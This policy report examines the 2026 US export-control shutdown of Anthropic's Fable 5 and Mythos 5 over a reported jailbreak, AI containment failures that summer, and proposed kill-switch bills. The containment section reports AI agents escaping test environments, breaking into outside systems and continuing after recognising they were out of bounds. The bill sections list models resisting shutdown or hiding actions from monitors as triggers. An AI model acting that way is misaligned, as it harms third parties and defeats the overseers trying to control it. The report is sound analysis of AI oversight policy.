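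Mythos 5 was the new version for Glasswing members, and Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. A technique for getting past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

The NSA was already using Mythos in April, and one source told Axios that other parts of the Defense Department were too (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026).

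### From a warning to a takedown

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy raised the matter on a call about something else, and the officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that other companies' models also worried him. At least five more companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

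The two sides give different accounts of that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote in a post summarised by Fortune (2026) that the government had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the control after he refused. Anthropic doesn't seem to dispute that it kept the models running. It told officials that the jailbreak was simple and that people could get the same results from other models.

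Anthropic received the formal letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Officials had long been uneasy about Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the government approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations due to receive the model. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and Amazon's tip does look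 less important if the government was already preparing to act. But Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported a worry about China.

The government has not published its assessment of the jailbreak, so outsiders can't use it to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks called the jailbreak a route to an operational "cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that it had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. The company later tested other models on the same material, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, is one of the few people outside the dispute who have read Amazon's report, which Anthropic chose to show her. She told Axios that the government's response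 seemed "way out of line" with the report.

### How a licence requirement removed a model

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. They became a worldwide shutdown in four steps:

1. Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.
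2. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
3. The letter treated access to the models as a release of technology. A Canadian using Fable 5 in Ohio therefore needed a licence, and so did Anthropic's own foreign employees.
4. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it let a foreigner through. Cutting everyone off was the safe way to comply that evening.

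The immediate deadline caused much of the damage. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have been able to check which of its larger customers employed only Americans and keep serving those, such as the intelligence agencies.

The letter cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these provisions against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

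The main legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Commerce Department had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, saying that remote use of cloud software did not. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user receives only the model's answers, not its weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed export rule exempts the compiled form of ordinary software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

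In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) is more favourable to the government's case. He argues that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover some of what Fable 5 writes about cyberattacks. He adds that a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, and the two sides disputed whether they were. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal software company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

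Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. An agency about to lose a model therefore had no formal way to stop the order. If the Post is right, the NSA had informal influence and used it to argue for controls.

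### The government's own users

The NSA's loss of access is the best documented. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (Defense One, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5. One of them thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

The interrupted work probably included red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said the NSA's director told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a test of the government's internal networks. The official also said the NSA's red teams lost Mythos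 because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. It isn't clear how much testing stopped or whether the teams carried on with an older version.

*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that an official said on the night of the order that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. But the government was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in those systems, so the order took away one of the tools that some of the people strengthening them relied on.

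It is also unclear why the NSA went without Mythos 5 for up to two weeks. The letter restricted foreigners, and the NSA employs US citizens. But the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which may have made it hard for the company to run the model for anyone, including the NSA. Commerce could have exempted the agency on the first weekend, but there is no public sign that it did.

Some government users probably noticed no change, because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available and civilian agencies could keep using Claude for everyday work. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some early testers also kept Mythos Preview, and it lists the US government among the organisations that had received the model. Other agencies may never have had Mythos. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key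 Anthropic models* describes its spread through the government as "rocky", including for a key cybersecurity agency that seemed an obvious candidate for it.

No report identifies a civilian agency that lost work because Fable 5 went offline, but private customers had more trouble. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* reports that developers found automated work frozen halfway through a task, and that companies hurried to replace Fable 5 with rival models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that software that automatically switches to the newest model was most at risk.

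The same thing could have happened to the hypothetical flood relief office, where a model summarises 400 claims a week. If its case software had switched to Fable 5 on 9 June, the summaries would have stopped on Friday night. On Monday the staff could have reconnected the software to Opus 4.8, which they had used the week before, and checked a sample of its summaries. The office would have lost a few days at most, even though it needs some model to meet its deadlines.

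No agency objected in public, but more than a hundred technology and security executives did. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that businesses, public agencies and researchers "have come to rely on these technologies". In the letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence Commerce had, whether weaker models could do the same things, and how much time Anthropic had to fix the problem before the order.

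### The return in two stages

| From | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Older Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Glasswing members | General public | Available |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody | Available |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved US organisations, including agencies | Nobody | Available |
| 1 July | Approved organisations, with others to follow | General public | Available |

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted Mythos 5's licence requirement for organisations on an approved list. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that many of the organisations were Fortune 500 companies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list also included government agencies. The letter allowed Lutnick to change the list "at any time", according to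 Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Fable 5 took longer to return. On 27 June the Defense Department and the NSA had still not agreed to its return, according to Axios, though other agencies considered it safe. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News (*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Anthropic restored public access the next day. Mythos 5 had been unavailable for at least 14 days and Fable 5 for almost 19.

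Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

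The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending networks. The Defense Department had expelled Anthropic in the winter for keeping two limits on Claude, and in June another part of the government kept a Claude model off the market until the company made it refuse more requests.

Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, to an approved list of users that included federal agencies. This order could reflect dependence, with officials restoring the model to those who needed it most while the public waited, but it is also consistent with the risks. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, which Mythos 5 largely lacked. The danger with Mythos 5 was that it might reach the wrong people, and an approved list addresses that. Fable 5 was meant for everyone, so a list could not help, and its return had to wait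 for better safeguards.

Two details count against dependence as the main explanation. The agencies on the list got Mythos 5 back on the same day as the private companies, but officials desperate for the model would presumably have restored their own access first. The Defense Department and the NSA were also the slowest to approve Fable 5. They may not have needed it, since the NSA used Mythos and the military was leaving Claude altogether.

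### Caution, retaliation or overreach

The administration presented the order as a last resort against a company that had not taken a warning seriously. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials said the order did not cover other companies' models because none was as capable as Mythos. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

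Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Amodei had called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties two days before the order. The company objected to how the government had acted. It wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it thought a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product. Anthropic argued that if the government treated every company this way, nobody could release a new model, because every model has some jailbreak.

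Some critics suspected the order was revenge. Hegseth made that easier to believe by celebrating it as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon "forever". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why Commerce had singled out one company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" or "extreme national-security hawkery". It also quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising Mythos as too dangerous to release.

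Others worried more about the method than the motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that companies now needed permission to release a frontier model, although Trump's executive order of 2 June had made government testing voluntary. Kessler partly supported this reading when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

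Officials were probably alarmed by Mythos in general, and bad relations with Anthropic made them less willing to accept its assurances. A real security worry better explains why the government lifted the controls after 18 days and why it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that same month. Revenge would explain why Anthropic was the only target, but not those two decisions. The security explanation is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that much weaker models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done, unless officials were mainly worried about what else a jailbreak might unlock.

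### Whether the order counts against hesitation

The government showed little sign that its dependence on AI providers made it hesitate. Lutnick's letter went out about a day after Jassy's call and relied on disputed evidence and doubtful legal authority. The shutdown that followed cut off an intelligence agency's access to a model it was using.

The government had very little to lose, though. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so hardly any office could have built a procedure around it, let alone cut staff. Anyone who lost it could go back to the model they had used the week before. Officials also expected from the start that the interruption would be short, and Anthropic and its private customers bore most of the losses.

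Mythos is the harder case because the NSA had been using some version of it since at least April and still reportedly asked for export controls. That request is weaker evidence against hesitation than it seems, because export controls are meant to keep a model from foreigners. The NSA may not have expected to lose Mythos itself, which happened only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. The agency may also have kept Mythos Preview. We therefore can't infer from the order whether the NSA would have supported a measure that it knew would leave its red teams without a comparable model.

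Anthropic's newest models were offline within five hours of the letter, while the military kept using the older Claude models it had built into its work for seven months after Trump ordered their removal. The military's dependence on Claude could explain the difference, but so could two other factors. Anthropic ran Fable 5 and Mythos 5 itself and could switch them off, whereas contractors ran the military's copies of Claude on sealed networks. The alleged dangers also differed, since officials feared that outsiders would misuse Mythos, but that Anthropic would restrict the military's use of Claude.

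An order against every Claude model would have been a much better test. In June it would have affected the military, which was still moving to other suppliers, and the civilian agencies that had returned to Claude in the spring. There is no sign that anyone in the government proposed such an order, and officials thought only Mythos was dangerous enough to justify one.

Withdrawing Fable 5 disrupted the government's work very little, partly because Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak within two days of the model's release. If they had found it a year later, agencies might have built Fable 5 into their case systems and retired the older models that made the withdrawal easy.

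## The summer 2026 containment failures and the proposed power to order shutdowns

In July 2026, a few weeks after Fable 5 went back on sale, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside companies since April. Meta later reported incidents of its own. All three companies supplied the federal government. In the earlier disputes, officials had worried that outsiders would misuse a model or that a supplier would restrict it. This time the models did something their developers did not intend, which is the danger people usually have in mind when they talk about shutting AI down.

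OpenAI's incident was the most serious of those with published details. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models found their own way onto the internet, whereas a vendor had mistakenly given Claude access to it. The non-profit Center for AI Safety reports that some of OpenAI's agents seem to have recognised that they were going beyond the test and carried on.

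*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) identifies one of the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and federal agencies began using models from that family during the summer. The government was therefore buying a model that had broken into a company, or one closely related to it.

### What the government did

The government has announced no withdrawal order over these incidents and has not told its own staff to stop using OpenAI's products. Instead, it bought more of them. ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil at the end of August, and GSA announced a 27-month price agreement with OpenAI in September. In early August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described technology companies pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing.

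The administration's main policy that summer was a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. President Trump had ordered it on 2 June, before the breach, in Executive Order 14409. *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August. A company may give the government a model up to 30 days before its public release, and officials then examine its hacking abilities. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that, under the executive order, this is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

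The White House did not publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called that decision "baffling", and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the text. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, welcomed the prospect of a national framework with "defined criteria". The criteria were still not public in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

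A review before public release would probably not have prevented the July breach, which happened during a company's internal testing. Officials had worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6.

The review may also be less voluntary than it looks. The Center for AI Safety notes that the government had already acted against Anthropic twice that year, first with the supply chain designation and then with export controls. A company that declined the review would have to consider whether the government might act against it too. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) treated government approval before release as the administration's existing practice. It also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

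Members of Congress responded mostly by writing letters. A group led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the breaches, and Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. Casar also asked the Speaker of the House to arrange hearings with the companies' chief executives.

### OpenAI's pauses and government service

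OpenAI paused some of its own work twice. On 18 August, Axios reported a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, which covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. The second pause came after a research model gained limited internet access.

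No public report links either pause to an interruption in government service, and the government's use of OpenAI's products grew during those weeks. ChatGPT became available on GenAI.mil 13 days after the report of the first pause. During the second pause, the Defense Department was completing its move from Claude to rival models, including OpenAI's, on classified networks.

This is to be expected, because a halt to training leaves existing models running. At most, it delays the next version, by about 11 days in the second case.

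A government order to halt training would therefore disrupt federal offices very little at first, though officials might still oppose one because they fear falling behind foreign rivals.

### Why no order followed

In June the Commerce Department took about a day to act against Fable 5 over a jailbreak whose seriousness was disputed. It issued no comparable order in July, when OpenAI's models had broken into another company. The government's dependence on OpenAI could explain the difference. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, while OpenAI's models were in use across civilian agencies and were replacing Claude on classified networks. If the government had withdrawn them in July, the military would have been giving up two of its main suppliers at once.

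The treatment of Anthropic and Meta counts against this explanation. The Defense Department was already removing Claude, and there is no public evidence that any agency depended on Meta's Llama models. If OpenAI escaped an order because the government needed it, officials should have been freer to act against the other two, yet they issued no order against either. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's incidents appear to have been less serious and civilian agencies were still using Claude.

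Officials also had no law written for ordering a model's withdrawal. The export controls used in June were meant to keep technology from foreigners, and would have been awkward to apply to a model that had escaped from an American laboratory. But the Commerce Department had acted on doubtful authority in June, and it could perhaps have required OpenAI to get a licence before its foreign employees worked on the unreleased model, which would have disrupted the project. Trump's February order against Claude had also shown that the government needed no new law to stop using a model itself. A lack of legal power therefore can't explain why the government kept buying ChatGPT, though it might explain why officials did not order a withdrawal.

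A better explanation is that the incidents arose in testing. OpenAI said that its evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), so the company had told the models to attack something, and they attacked the wrong target. Taking ChatGPT away from federal caseworkers would not have made OpenAI's laboratory more secure.

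This explanation has limits too. If a model learned in training to pursue a goal after recognising that it was out of bounds, it may do the same for a customer. An agency that gives an AI agent access to its files would want to know about that tendency, even if it first appeared in testing. And even if the danger was confined to the laboratory, the government could have ordered OpenAI to suspend certain tests until it had secured them. Such an order would have barely affected federal offices, so their dependence on ChatGPT can hardly explain why the government didn't issue one.

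OpenAI's response also made a shutdown order seem less necessary. It increased its monitoring of internal agents, strengthened security and slowed some research. On 7 August it announced that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might be the first to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the release would take longer. This fits the administration's account of the June order, which is that officials leave a company alone if it moves quickly to fix the problem.

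This policy's weakness is that a company's repairs may not work. The Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI had already dealt with an internal incident involving its agents on 4 July and continued training. The breach of Hugging Face followed within days. The incident that led to the September pause came after the August improvements.

The testing context and OpenAI's cooperation explain most of the government's restraint. Dependence may have added to it, and could plausibly explain why officials expanded their purchases without any public sign of hesitation, but no official has publicly cited it. The July case also did not really test whether dependence would hold the government back, because nobody in the government seems to have concluded that the models agencies were using had become too dangerous to run.

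### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the government a clear power to shut models down. In their announcement, they complained that the Commerce Department had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would cover companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them.

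These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. A company that broke these rules could be fined up to $2 million a day.

The emergency power would work as follows:

1. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. It must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
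2. The Secretary of Homeland Security orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company complies as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and records, and notifies users where it can.
4. CISA checks that the company has complied, and the Secretary reports to Congress.
5. The company may ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

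A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A provider at the bill's revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A provider that earned $20 billion a year would lose a little over a third of its revenue and could, in principle, pay the fine and keep the model running. The department could then ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

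There are four kinds of covered incident:

- A model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

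None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to both the OpenAI breach and the June dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it isn't clear that the emergency power would have applied to either. OpenAI could have argued its incident was part of a structured test. CISA could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left that environment. The June case is simpler because a jailbreak that lets people misuse a model is not a covered incident unless something worse follows.

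Officials could use the proposed power only after an incident had happened. This would reduce one cause of hesitation, because they would no longer have to weigh a certain disruption against a danger that only experts could see, but they could not use the power to prevent the first accident.

The bill makes some allowance for customers who depend on a model. When CISA writes the rules on shutdown ability, it must consider milder measures such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability, or moving "an operation dependent on such technology" to a backup system or an earlier version. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The flood relief office would be far better off switching to last year's model than suddenly losing service, provided the older model didn't have the same fault. A department reluctant to order a shutdown could also cite these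 provisions to justify a milder order.

### Would the orders reach the military?

The AI Kill Switch Act contains no exemption for military or intelligence use. The Director of National Intelligence would have a say in the decision but could not veto it, and the bill gives the Defense Secretary no formal role. The military, the most dependent user, therefore could not formally block an order. But the secretaries all serve the same president, and the Defense Secretary could appeal to him.

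The larger gap is that an order to the provider would not stop copies of a model that the provider does not control, such as the copies of Claude that contractors ran on the military's sealed networks. CISA might be able to order the contractor separately, but only if the contractor met the bill's revenue test. It could not order the Defense Department to switch off a copy the department ran itself, because the bill applies only to companies that earn money from the technology.

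CISA could try to close the gap by requiring providers to build a remote shutdown into every copy they supply. But the Defense Department excluded Anthropic partly because it feared such interference, and it would probably not welcome a switch that the supplier could operate on its most sensitive networks. OpenAI should be able to carry out a shutdown order there if its military service runs only in the cloud, as the company says.

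The other bill introduced in the House that day, the FRONTIER Act, does mention the government's own activity. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored it, and its five original cosponsors included the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

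| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident that has already happened | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| What the order can stop | Running the model, and users' access to it | Development, deployment and the developer's internal use |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
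| Highest fine for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, with criminal penalties for wilful violations |
| Military and intelligence use | No exemption | Excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" |

The exclusion in the last row comes from the definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The definition covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon, acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

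Under a narrow reading, the exclusion only prevents the Commerce Department from treating an ordinary military operation as a catastrophe. An air strike that killed 60 enemy soldiers, for example, would not be a reason to suspend the model that helped plan it. The text doesn't settle whether the exclusion would also apply if the model in a targeting system began to hide information from its operators. Lawyers for the Defense Department could argue that running the system is lawful federal activity and that any risk from it falls outside the Act. Lawyers for the Commerce Department could answer that nobody authorised the model to deceive its operators.

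Even under the broad reading, the exclusion does not fully exempt the military. If the same model also endangered civilian customers, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its deployment on that ground, and the military might lose access too.

The FRONTIER Act would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The measures would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so the more useful a model is to the government, the more risk would be acceptable. A body that found an imminent danger would have to report it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, whatever the model's benefits.

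The Act would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. To use export controls as they did in June, officials would have to base the order on other grounds. The clause is probably meant to apply to the regulation of developers, since it would be odd to forbid an agency to stop using software it considered dangerous.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, thought the FRONTIER Act did not address the containment problem exposed in July. He wanted to add rules on containing AI models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

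### The proposals of November and December

Lawmakers proposed broader powers in the autumn. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, Targeted News Service reported, but Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. The same day, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues explain.

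MONITOR would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally, so it most closely fits the circumstances of the July breach.

SAFE also comes closest to a halt order on development. It would let the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a separate "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That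 authority would take effect almost immediately, and most of the rest of the bill after 18 months.

Approval before release lets a government that depends on AI refuse a model before any office relies on it. An emergency order against a model that agencies have used for a year would expose them to the full disruption of switching. A licensing system would let officials make more of the hard decisions before release, but it would not help with a fault that appeared only afterward. It could also leave agencies without a model from a provider that retired its old one on schedule while the government was still refusing to license the new one.

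Neither Jacobs' announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues describes how SAFE or MONITOR would treat models on military networks. If the final texts apply only to companies that develop models, they could leave the same gap for government-run copies as the AI Kill Switch Act does.

### What has become law

None of these bills is law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse unless reintroduced. Executive Order 14409 is in force, but it created only the voluntary review. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI oversight and transparency, but these don't give the federal government the power to order shutdowns.

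The main dispute is over how much the law should require. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders for binding government standards, arguing that voluntary transparency would continue to fall short. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. In June Anthropic had asked for a legal process that would let the government block such releases.

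The government can drop a model from its own systems, exclude a supplier on security grounds, or try export controls again. But until Congress acts, no law authorizes it to order a company to shut down a model that has escaped human control.

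## Governments outside the United States that rely on American models

The US government has no law written for shutting down a dangerous model, but it has authority over the companies that run most of them. A foreign government that buys the same models can tell its own staff to stop using them, but it can't order an American company to stop running a model in an American data centre or prevent Washington from cutting off its access.

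The United Kingdom relies on American models. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The committee listed ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The European Union has gone further by giving its executive, the European Commission, powers over models sold in Europe.

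| Measure | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stop its own offices using a model | Yes | Yes, each member state for its own offices |
| Make a provider withdraw a model from customers on its territory | No dedicated power | Yes, through the Commission |
| Stop a model running in another country | No | No |
| Stop Washington from withdrawing a model | No | No |

### British agreements and deployments

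Britain's published agreements with the providers are loose. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). The two sides planned to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. An agreement with OpenAI followed in July, covering security research, possible investment in British data centres and uses in public services such as education, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech With New OpenAI Partnership*. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) came in December and included plans for scientific research.

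The Anthropic agreement and the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* are voluntary and not legally binding. The UK government can withdraw from either, but neither gives it a right to continued service. A binding contract would not have helped much in June, because the US government had forbidden Anthropic to supply the model.

Humphrey, the British government's set of AI tools for civil servants, uses models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that it would build a pilot assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with help for jobseekers. The government also has a £400 million deal with Google Cloud for its defence and intelligence services, according to The Week's *Is the UK government getting too close to Big Tech?*, although a cloud contract doesn't necessarily involve a frontier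 model.

One critic of Humphrey, quoted in News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance*, argued that the government can't regulate these companies effectively while "baking them into its inner workings". Goodwin and Salem raised the same worry about Washington.

It is hard to tell how much of this use has become operational dependence. The UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to check the tools' output (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). If the ministry had to give up a model at short notice, it would probably start by asking its offices what they used the model for, as the US health department did in March.

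Parliament has looked more closely at the companies that supply software and cloud services. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) said the public sector depends on a few large providers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and called the government "worryingly comfortable" with this dependence. The public sector spends more than £26 billion a year on digital technology, but a witness from the think tank Re:State told the committee that nobody maps the spending comprehensively.

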